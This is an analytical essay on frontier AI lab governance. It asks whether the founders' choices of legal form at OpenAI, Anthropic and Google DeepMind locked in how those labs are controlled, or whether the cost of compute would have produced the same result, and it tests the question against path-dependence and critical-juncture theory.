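# Did early choices lock in how frontier AI is governed? Critical junctures, path dependence and the cost of compute

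## What was decided early on, and what might it have settled?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the few companies able to build them. The three companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm, which makes Gemini. People in the field call them labs, although all three now sell products on a very large scale. Between 2010 and 2021, a few founders and buyers gave each lab its legal form. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google, OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit, and Anthropic's founders chose a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Observers disagree about how much those choices still matter, because frontier AI costs so much to build that the need for money alone may have determined how the labs are governed.

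Most of that cost is compute, the processing power that labs use to train and run their models. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Donors do not supply money on that scale. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier needs investors, a rich parent company or a stock market listing, and whoever provides the money may want a say in how the lab is run.

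### Control inside the company and rules from outside

Governance of an AI lab means who can appoint and dismiss its leaders, who can stop a model, and what duties bind those people. Part of this is set inside the company, by its certificate of incorporation (the founding document that states its purpose and classes of shares) and its contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors runs a company's business or directs those who do, and in practice the board hires and fires the chief executive. So the power to fill board seats matters more than almost any other.

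The rest of the answer comes from outside the companies, from statutes, courts and public officials. Officials can also shape a company's own rules. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions. Under one of them, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

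### The legal forms

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win the board seats. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. The company raises outside money by selling new shares, which give their buyers influence. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties, but the company has no public purpose for anyone to enforce. The certificate can also give a single class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. This matters a great deal for the AI labs because it lets a company sell most of its economic value while holders of another class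 keep control of the board.

A **nonprofit** has no shareholders. In Delaware, its members elect the governing body unless its founding documents provide otherwise, and many nonprofits let the sitting directors pick their successors. Its funding comes from gifts and grants, which carry neither a vote nor a share of any surplus. Because nobody owns the organisation, enforcing its purpose falls mainly to the state. In California, Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. Corporations Code section 5142 doesn't let ordinary donors or concerned citizens sue over a breach, but it does allow the nonprofit itself or a member acting in its name, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises to do so.

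A nonprofit that needs more money than gifts provide can set up a **for-profit subsidiary** and keep control of it. The nonprofit's board decides who runs the subsidiary, and investors put money only into the subsidiary. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* explains that such investors can take a share of the profits but typically get no seat on the nonprofit's board, because a seat would look like a conflict of interest. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's subsidiary at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but got no seat on the nonprofit's board. The charitable purpose still belongs to the parent, so the attorney general remains the main enforcer.

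OpenAI's subsidiary of 2019 was also a **capped-profit company**. No statute defines this form. Instead, a contract limits what investors can earn, and anything above the limit goes to the nonprofit. Ebrahim gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its initial investment, so a $1 billion stake could return up to $100 billion. Control and enforcement work as they do for any other subsidiary of a nonprofit. The cap changes the terms for investors, and by 2024 they wanted different ones. According to Ebrahim, a $6.6 billion funding round late that year would have turned into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business without caps.

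A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company with an extra duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. As in an ordinary company, investors buy shares and shareholders elect the board. The duty is loose, because directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty under it to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so those people cannot sue to enforce it.

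Only shareholders can sue, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the valuation of about $500 billion that OpenAI used in October 2025, 2% of its unlisted for-profit company was worth about $10 billion. Anthropic's shares opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), so holders of about 18,000 shares could have met the threshold that day. Suing has therefore become much easier at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but winning has not, because the same loose standard applies to directors at both companies.

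The public benefit corporation (PBC) form does give directors room to refuse money. Once the board of an ordinary Delaware company has decided to sell control, the *Revlon* duty requires it to seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery has held that PBC directors need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the public benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the form permits directors to weigh the public interest, but the company thought this insufficient because the form does not make them directly accountable for doing so.

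Anthropic's remedy was a **purpose trust**. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can take misbehaving trustees to court. Delaware also allows a trust that serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries. Under the statute, as reprinted by the legal research site Counsel Stack, such a trust can be enforced by an "enforcer", whom the trust's terms or, failing that, the Court of Chancery appoints. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect a majority of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes the design. The company chose the first trustees, the trustees choose their successors, and each serves a one-year term. Outside investors put money into the company, not the trust, which holds special shares that carry board votes but almost no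 financial value. The trust agreement names the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders as enforcers. The public cannot take the trustees to court, but shareholders whose financial interests the trustees are supposed to weigh against the mission can, if their group qualifies.

A **subsidiary of a larger firm** is the simplest case. The parent holds the shares, so it appoints the directors and can replace them, and it pays for everything. Someone outside the group can enforce a public purpose only if the parent has promised them one in a contract. The parent's shareholders may object to its spending on the subsidiary, but their complaint would be about their investment. DeepMind has been in this position since Google bought it.

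### A short chronology

| Date | Lab | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the company in London |
| 2014 | DeepMind | Google buys the company |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Founders including Sam Altman and Elon Musk set it up as a nonprofit |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Musk leaves the board; OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of principles |
| 2019 | OpenAI | The nonprofit creates a capped-profit subsidiary; Microsoft invests $1 billion |
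| 2021 | Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff found the company as a PBC |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman as chief executive; he returns within days |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | The for-profit arm becomes a PBC under a renamed nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | A jury rejects Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins |
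| November 2026 | Anthropic | The company lists its shares on Nasdaq |
| December 2026 | OpenAI | News reports put its own listing in the first half of 2027 |

The sums at stake in 2026 were far larger than those of the founding years. Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, citing AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns*). Money may also have played a part. By December, OpenAI had cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays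 IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

None of the three labs now fits a single textbook form, though Google DeepMind comes closest, as a subsidiary. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent, the Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the reorganisation closed the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, yet the Foundation appoints every director. The 26% measures the Foundation's claim on the company's value, while its right to appoint directors comes from a separate class of shares. Ebrahim conflates the two in taking the 26% to mean that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. Not For Private Gain's *November update* makes the narrower criticism that only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but others can also remove them.

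Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a purpose trust attached. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect a majority of the directors, while one special share gives 50.1% of the votes on most other matters to a company owned by the co-founders. The filing also describes non-voting Class N shares, held mainly by business partners. OpenAI's Class N shares, by contrast, are the ones through which its nonprofit keeps control, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).

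### Two explanations

One explanation is that the early choices mattered most, because the founders' decisions set the terms on which everyone later had to bargain. For example, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, two attorneys general could review its plans a decade later. Its first proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the version that went through kept the nonprofit in control. If the founders had started an ordinary company in 2015, the officials would have had no charity to protect. Political scientists call a short period when choices have unusual weight a critical juncture. They use the term path dependence for the way earlier steps make later steps in the same direction more likely.

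The structural explanation starts with the cost of compute. To stay at the frontier, a lab has to raise billions, then tens of billions, and those who can provide that much expect returns and some influence. OpenAI's nonprofit found that donations were not enough and created a company that could take investment. DeepMind got its resources by selling itself. Anthropic's founders designed their company for investors from the outset and have now taken it to the stock market, and OpenAI expects to follow. On this view, if founders had chosen other forms, their labs would have either ended up with similar arrangements or fallen behind.

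Both sides can accept that the labs needed the money, but they disagree about whether it also determined who is in charge. The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's whole board is weaker evidence that the nonprofit origin still binds than it first appears, because, as Transformer notes, the two boards were almost identical when the new structure took effect. A power that directors exercise mostly over themselves may not restrain them much. Since the formal documents can't resolve the question, it has to be tested on cases in which the holder of a power and the providers of capital wanted different things. Each case needs to be judged by the same criteria: whether the founders had real alternatives, whether the outcome could have gone another way, what has kept the arrangement in place since, whether it held under pressure, and whether similar labs ended up with different arrangements.

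The answer matters to anyone starting a lab today. If early choices last, founders can most easily establish a duty of safety in the certificate of incorporation, because every later change needs the consent of people with large sums at stake. If the need for capital determines how labs are governed, careful drafting at the start achieves little, and founders would do better to save their bargaining power for the funding contracts, especially for clauses like the one that would have turned the 2024 investment in OpenAI into debt.

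The question matters to someone designing a trust because of the clauses that let others override it. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could amend the trust's terms without the trustees' agreement, and present this as a failsafe. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Such clauses may go unused for years if arrangements tend to persist, but if financial pressure tends to win, it will be applied through them.

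Legislators can rely on the labs' own governance structures or place duties directly on any company that builds frontier models. A law that relies on the structures can also strengthen the people who police them, for instance by letting more parties sue when a company neglects its stated public benefit. That makes sense only if the structures still constrain the labs when whoever pays for the compute wants otherwise. If they don't, direct duties are safer, because they apply whatever a company's founders wrote.

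## How can a claim of lock-in be tested?

It is hard to show that an early choice still shapes a company, because founders tend to remember their own decisions as the ones that counted, and anyone looking back can make a result seem inevitable. Social scientists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly by studying party systems, welfare states and technical standards. Their work explains fairly exactly how lock-in happens and what evidence would count against a claim of lock-in.

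### What keeps an arrangement going

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1968 that an arrangement may survive for a different reason from the one that created it. Some cause, X, produces an arrangement, Y. Y then produces a condition, D, which reproduces Y in the next period, so Y can continue after X has gone. Suppose a founder sets up a board whose members choose their own successors. They choose people who believe in the board's role, and those people keep the board as it is, even if the founder leaves or changes their mind. Anyone who claims lock-in therefore has to identify D as well as the original cause.

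In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson limited the term "path dependence" to processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. Some authors use the term more broadly to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is nearly always true.

He illustrated this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw changes the proportions by less than one percentage point. The proportions settle at values that nobody could have predicted at the start and that depend mostly on the early draws.

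Pierson took from the economist W. Brian Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that come true because people act on them. A lab's legal form has some of each. An unusual structure is expensive to draft, lawyers and investors learn how it works, and partners sign contracts based on it. A 1996 article by Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner, listed in the bibliography of the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics' *Path Dependence*, applies increasing returns, herd behaviour and cognitive biases to the contracts companies write. Organisations also have internal reasons to stay as they are. David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) compares an organisation's channels and codes for passing on information to durable machinery, which is costly to replace once everyone depends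 on it.

Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets are. Laws bind people who never agreed to them and usually can't opt out. Officials can use their authority to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage in power can grow into a large one. People also struggle to tell whether a political arrangement is working, because politics has no equivalent of price. Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's work on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. These figures cover only groups that succeeded, so they don't show how many founders' plans failed. A study of only the three leading AI labs has the same weakness.

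Frontier labs fall between a government and an ordinary firm. Their charters are hard to amend, but their staff can join a rival, their customers can switch to another model, and their investors can put their money elsewhere. This market pressure can correct or destroy an arrangement that would last for generations in a constitution. Increasing returns should therefore be weaker at the labs than in most of Pierson's political cases, which makes the structural explanation more plausible at the outset.

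In *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance*, Lucian Bebchuk and Mark Roe (1999) use path dependence to explain why companies in some rich countries have many small shareholders while those in others are controlled by one family or bank, even though they all compete in the same world markets. Part of their answer is that the existing pattern of ownership affects which pattern is most efficient later, because people have already invested in making it work. Another part is that whoever has control can block a change that would benefit the company as a whole.

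Suppose a controlling shareholder owns 40% of a company whose shares are worth 100, and gets private benefits worth another 8 from control. Giving up control would raise the value of the shares to 112. The combined gain would be 4, because the total would go from 108 to 112. But the controller would gain only 4.8 on the shares and lose the 8, and so keeps the old structure. The other shareholders could in principle pay the controller to step aside, but each would rather let the others pay.

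Bebchuk and Roe also described how companies with a given ownership structure lobby for legal rules that suit it, and how those rules then favour that structure. Their mechanism fits founders with special voting shares well but fits Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust badly, because trustees with no financial stake lose little by giving way. Something else, such as a legal duty or their own convictions, has to make them resist.

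### Arthur's model, with numbers

Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), models how trivial early events can decide which of two technologies prevails when both improve with use. His examples included steam and petrol cars. The model works just as well for founders choosing between two legal forms as for buyers choosing between two engines.

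Founders arrive one at a time, and each chooses once between form A and form B. Type R founders prefer A and type S founders prefer B. Let nA be the number of founders who have already chosen A, and nB the number who have chosen B. An R founder gets 10 + nA from A and 8 + nB from B. An S founder gets 8 + nA from A and 10 + nB from B. In a tie, founders choose the form their type prefers. Each arrival is equally likely to be R or S, and an observer knows everything except the order in which the founders arrive.

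At the start, everyone follows their own taste. If the first three founders all happen to be type R, an S founder who comes next would get 11 from A and only 10 from B, so even S founders choose A. That widens the lead and makes A still more attractive to later founders. The same happens in reverse if B gets three ahead, so a lead of three locks in either form.

Until one form leads by three, each founder moves the lead up or down by one at random, so by symmetry each form is equally likely to win. The average wait is nine founders. After the first founder, one form leads by one. There is a one in four chance that the next two founders both favour the leader, which takes the lead to three. Otherwise one form or the other is again ahead by exactly one. It therefore takes four such pairs on average, or eight founders, plus the first.

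The form the first founder picks wins two times out of three. The subsidy needed to reverse the result rises with time. A subsidy of 1 to anyone who chooses B wins back the S founders when A leads by three, but it takes 28 when A leads by thirty.

Lock-in here depends on increasing returns. If each adoption instead made a form less attractive, so that the payoffs became 10 − nA and so on, both types would choose the form that had fallen behind as soon as the other got three ahead. The lead would never exceed three, and the two forms would end up with equal shares whatever the order of arrival. Nonprofit labs that depend on the same few donors might be in this position, because each new lab leaves less money for the rest.

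Suppose returns are increasing again, and everyone who chooses A also gets a bonus, which stands for anything that makes A better at raising money for compute. With a bonus of 3, the first founder chooses A whichever type arrives, because even an S founder gets 11 from A and 10 from B. Form A then wins every time, whatever the order of arrival. Smaller bonuses give results in between.

| Bonus for A | Lead at which A locks in | Lead at which B locks in | Chance that A wins | Average number of founders before lock-in |
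| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 3 | from the start | never | 1 | none |

The bonus represents the advantage that investors' money gives to one form. People who explain AI governance by the founders' choices think it is close to 0, and people who explain it by capital think it is 3 or more. The answer could easily lie in between, where history matters but the odds are uneven.

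The model also shows why the final result is poor evidence by itself. A wins half the time if the bonus is 0 and always if the bonus is 3, so seeing A win only doubles the odds of the structural explanation relative to its rival. A lab that prospers under form B is far more informative, because nobody would choose B if the bonus were 3.

Unlike the founders in Arthur's model, real founders look ahead, can change form later, and include a few who have far more influence than the rest. Looking ahead probably strengthens lock-in, since Arthur found in the 1989 article that expectations about what others will choose can have that effect. The chance to change form later weakens it.

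### What makes a moment critical

The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, objected to borrowing Arthur's picture of many small accidents. Arthur gives the example of an island where drivers settle by chance on one side of the road. Historically, officials introduced a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread driving on the right across much of Europe. Powerful people made the choice for everyone else. AI labs began in the same way, with a handful of founders, donors and buyers making the decisions.

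Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a period that is short compared with the process that follows it, and during which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they are before or afterwards. The period has to be critical for a particular institution, because the same year may be uneventful for another. They distinguish critical junctures from tipping points, where a cause builds up steadily until it triggers a change, and the date of the change has no special importance. The cost of compute is a cause of this kind. A lab whose bills outgrow its donations will have to find investors at some point, and the meeting at which it decides to do so may look more decisive than it was.

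They offered a formula for how critical a juncture is:

criticalness = (P1 − P0) ÷ (1 − ln P1) × ln(T1 ÷ T0)

P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P1 is its probability afterwards. T0 is how long the juncture lasted, T1 is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first part, the probability jump, is higher when the probability rises a lot and ends close to 1. The second, temporal leverage, is higher when a short juncture has a long effect.

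Capoccia and Kelemen compared a decision that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 years before an outcome with one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 only hours before. The probability part of the score is 0.331 for the first (0.5 divided by 1.511) and 0.048 for the second (0.05 divided by 1.051). They gave no durations, but if the early decision took a month and came five years before the outcome, and the late one took an hour and came five hours before, the full scores are about 1.4 and 0.08. This agrees with their judgement that the earlier decision could be more critical. They didn't expect historians to calculate such scores, since nobody knows the probabilities that precisely, but the formula is useful because anyone using it has to say what they are claiming.

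By this test, the founding period from 2010 to 2021 cannot be a single critical juncture for how labs are governed in late 2026. It lasted eleven years and only five have passed since, so the ratio of the second to the first is below one and its logarithm is negative. Capoccia and Kelemen do not count a period with a negative score as a juncture. Each lab's decisions have to be tested separately. If OpenAI's founders took a year to settle on a nonprofit in 2015, and the outcome is the structure of October 2025, the ratio is about ten to one and that decision could have been a critical juncture.

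Their example from European law shows how to tell a critical decision from one that is merely famous. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. It gave the court a steady supply of cases, national judges an ally and private litigants a new legal tool, and each group's use of it encouraged the others. In 1963 and 1964 the court established in two landmark rulings that European law gives individuals rights and overrides national law.

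Capoccia and Kelemen rated the article critical and the rulings much less so. The court had a standing interest in expanding European law and plenty of cases in which to do it, so it might well have made the rulings later if it hadn't made them then. The same question applies to every important date in a lab's history. If the founders had not acted that year, would they or someone else have done the same thing soon afterwards?

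Capoccia and Kelemen recommended reconstructing what the people involved could have done instead, while strictly limiting speculation. The best alternatives to study are those that decision-makers had available, considered and narrowly rejected. Capoccia and Kelemen's model is the historian Henry Turner's study of January 1933. Turner used previously unavailable documents to show that about a dozen men decided whether Hitler became chancellor, and that a military government was a real alternative. That juncture lasted a month, and the regime that followed lasted twelve years. Comparing similar cases can also help, because one organisation may have done what another only considered.

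Scholars disagree about how free a choice has to be. The sociologist James Mahoney took a strict view in a 2000 article. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), which discusses that article, quotes him as requiring starting events that earlier conditions cannot explain. He also distinguished sequences that reinforce themselves from reactive sequences, in which each event provokes the next. OpenAI's history contains something like a reactive sequence. Its nonprofit origin gave attorneys general a reason to review its reorganisation, and the review led to new conditions. A founder's choice can thus have lasting effects without locking anything in. Pierson's narrower definition would exclude this sequence because nothing in it made nonprofit control more attractive over time.

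Scholars also disagree about whether a juncture that ends without change can be critical. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier's *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991) studies eight Latin American countries using five steps: the conditions beforehand, a conflict or shock, the critical juncture, its aftermath, and a lasting legacy. On this view, a juncture needs a legacy. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, which David Collier later edited with Gerardo Munck, also treats a juncture as critical only if it leaves a legacy of change that would not have come about anyway.

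Capoccia and Kelemen disagreed, because studying only the moments that led to change biases the sample. Their formula can register a near miss. If the existing arrangement seems 90% likely to survive, drops to 30% in a crisis and then recovers to 90%, a simple comparison of before and after shows no change. When the recovery is measured from the low point, the probability part of the score is 0.54. Near misses matter for AI because some of the most revealing episodes changed little formally, such as DeepMind's failed attempt to win more independence from Google.

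### What the critics dispute

Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argued in 2010 that the emphasis on free choice leads scholars to neglect what came before. Some earlier conditions, which they called critical antecedents, combine with events during the juncture to produce the long-run result. The political scientist Thad Dunning observes that some accounts, such as Pierson's, combine contingency and determinism. This combination is probably the realistic position for AI labs. The founders did not control whether a rich donor was available in a given year, yet this affected what they could choose. If such conditions explain the whole outcome, however, the founders' choice adds nothing, and the case supports the structural explanation.

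Kathleen Thelen thinks models based on the history of the typewriter keyboard make politics look too open at the start and too fixed later on. Institutions often change gradually, so no single date captures the change. Scholars who follow this approach describe layering, where people add new rules on top of old ones; drift, where the rules stay the same but changed circumstances alter their effect; and conversion, where people turn old rules to new purposes. All three could happen at an AI lab without any amendment to its charter. A board might keep its right to stop a release while the company shortens the time for safety testing, until the board has too little information to use that right. Someone who compared only the lab's governing documents would miss this shift in control.

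The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made the most sweeping attack on claims of lock-in, though they mainly targeted the claim that markets get stuck with bad products. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three cases. An early choice may persist and do no harm, like parting one's hair on the left for life. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or it may turn out badly even though people knew of a better option they could have reached. Only the last case challenges the view that markets choose well, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought it would be rare, because people who can see a better option have a reason to organise and get it.

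The standard example of lock-in was the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David presented in 1985 as clearly inferior to the Dvorak layout. He repeated a claim that typists would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the evidence in 1990. They also rejected the popular story that the VHS video format beat a better rival, Betamax.

Pierson replied that their argument works best for products. An investor can buy into a promising technology early and profit when it wins, but nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to profit from it. He added that explaining why something happened requires knowing about mistakes, even unavoidable ones. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) defined path dependence as a property of contingent processes that do not reverse, which leaves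 out efficiency.

Lock-in is hard to test for partly because the word has more than one meaning. An encyclopedia entry on the legal site FindLaw says that in this literature it means being stuck with something bad, or at least shut out from something better. I think a neutral definition suits AI labs more. A lab is locked in when leaving its path has become very difficult or practically impossible. Whether that is harmful depends on whose interests are considered, since a safety duty that investors cannot remove is a nuisance to them but may be exactly what the public wants. Founders would still want to ask Liebowitz and Margolis's question, whether a better form was available when they signed, but a lab can be locked in whatever the answer.

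### Path dependence in research on AI

Scholars have rarely applied this theory to the governance of AI companies. As of 2026, no well-known study tests the founding of the frontier labs against criteria for a critical juncture. Most work that uses these ideas is about the technology or its effects on society.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it happens to suit the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which progressed slowly for decades until researchers found that graphics chips designed for video games were very good at the calculations involved. This is path dependence much like Arthur's, and it bears indirectly on governance because an approach that rewards ever more computing favours whoever can pay for it.

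Other authors write about lock-in on a much larger scale. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argued that very advanced AI could let a society preserve its values and institutions for an extremely long time. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs and then repeat them back. In usage records for ChatGPT's underlying models, they found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. The loop resembles Stinchcombe's, but it concerns what users believe, not who controls the companies.

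*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, comes closest to the subject. It argues that the pursuit of profit can pull OpenAI and Anthropic away from their public purposes despite their unusual corporate structures. Because it describes gradual change under financial pressure, it is closer to Thelen and the structural explanation than to Mahoney. It leaves open whether a different founding choice would have better withstood that pressure.

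### The five tests

Five tests follow from this work. They are stricter than the usual practice of telling a lab's story from its founding and pointing out the connections.

The test of open alternatives, which comes from Capoccia and Kelemen's limit on speculation, is whether the people who made the choice could really have chosen something else. The best evidence is documents from the time. Memoirs and later interviews are weaker because the people involved now know how things turned out.

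Contingency is a separate test. In Arthur's model, with a bonus of 3 for form A, S founders are free to choose B and receive 10, but none do because A would give them 11. The result is certain even though the alternative is open. The test is therefore whether earlier conditions left the result in doubt, including doubt about whether someone else would have done the same thing a year or two later.

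Stinchcombe is the source of the requirement for a reproduction mechanism, and Pierson, Bebchuk and Roe supply the likely candidates. The mechanism has to be something other than the original cause, which is hard to show in companies this young. Sam Altman still runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, still runs Anthropic. While the founders are in charge, an arrangement may survive simply because they want it to.

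The test of persistence under pressure addresses Thelen's concern that an institution can keep its form but lose its function. The test requires an actual conflict between the holder of a power and the suppliers of capital, so a long period without conflict doesn't count.

One test, from the comparative tradition of Collier and Collier, is whether similar cases diverged. If labs with similar needs for money began differently and still differ in who can dismiss their leaders or stop a model, the need for money did not determine how they are governed. Capoccia and Kelemen warned that when cases happen one after another, people in the later ones may have learned from the earlier ones. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies are not independent cases. A difference between them might be a response to OpenAI's experience, which would still be an effect of history but not of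 two separate founding choices.

| Test | Evidence for lock-in by early choices | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open alternatives | Drafts, letters or offers show that the founders seriously considered another form and could have paid for it | The other form existed only in theory, or nobody would have funded it |
| Contingency | The decision turned on a few people or on timing, and earlier conditions did not clearly point to it | Other people in the same position would probably have done the same, then or soon afterwards |
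| Reproduction mechanism | A law, a contract or a group with something to lose keeps the arrangement in place and would do so without the founders | The arrangement depends on the founders' goodwill, or investors would choose it afresh today |
| Persistence under pressure | Someone used a power against the wishes of those who supply the capital, and the decision held | The power disappeared, or it survived on paper while its holders stopped using it |
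| Divergence from similar cases | Labs that need similar sums still differ in who controls them, and the differences go back to how they began | Labs that began differently now have much the same arrangements |

A lab can pass some of the five tests and fail others, and which ones it passes matters more than how many. If an arrangement fails on contingency but has a strong reproduction mechanism, it is durable, but its founders deserve little credit or blame for it because capital would have produced it anyway. If an arrangement passes on open alternatives and contingency but gives way under pressure, the founders had a real choice, but its effects did not last. If change was possible and the old arrangement survived, the case is a near miss and gives some evidence of how strong the arrangement is.

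Contingency and divergence from similar cases are the most useful tests for telling the two explanations apart, since both predict that some arrangements will last. Evidence on these tests is also the scarcest, because there are only a few frontier labs and nobody can observe how 2015 would have gone with different donors. Often the evidence supports no more than a "probably". If no one has yet challenged a power, we don't know whether it would persist under pressure, so it should not count as having passed that test.

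## Would the cost of compute have produced the same result anyway?

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, on two graphics cards in less than a week. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, the research institute that produces most public estimates of compute. Supporters of the structural explanation think that such a large rise in spending would have weakened any legal structure that restricted a lab's investors.

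### How the bill grew

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, measured the early part of the rise in compute. Their analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, estimated that the computation used to train well-known AI systems grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. The amount had doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Even so, the analysis estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy.

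The price of compute cannot by itself explain why DeepMind's founders sold to Google in 2014, because most results between 2012 and 2014 used between one and eight chips. Even in 2018, a wealthy donor could still have paid for the largest runs. If cost shaped these early decisions, it did so through the compute founders expected to need later, and they could have disagreed about that.

By 2023, the cost of training a frontier model had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) bases this estimate on 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. It assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, and counts the value lost during a training run as part of the run's cost. A three-month run therefore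 costs about 8% of what its chips are worth, plus electricity.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train on this measure, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. A rich donor might have covered the training cost, but someone still had to pay for the hardware. A frontier lab therefore needs either enough capital to buy its chips or a company with that capital to rent them from.

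Staff are expensive too. For four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost when their equity was included, and 19% to 33% when it was not. A nonprofit can't offer its staff equity. This part of the structural case doesn't depend on chips, and it applied to DeepMind and OpenAI from their first years, when they were already competing with Google and Facebook for the same few people.

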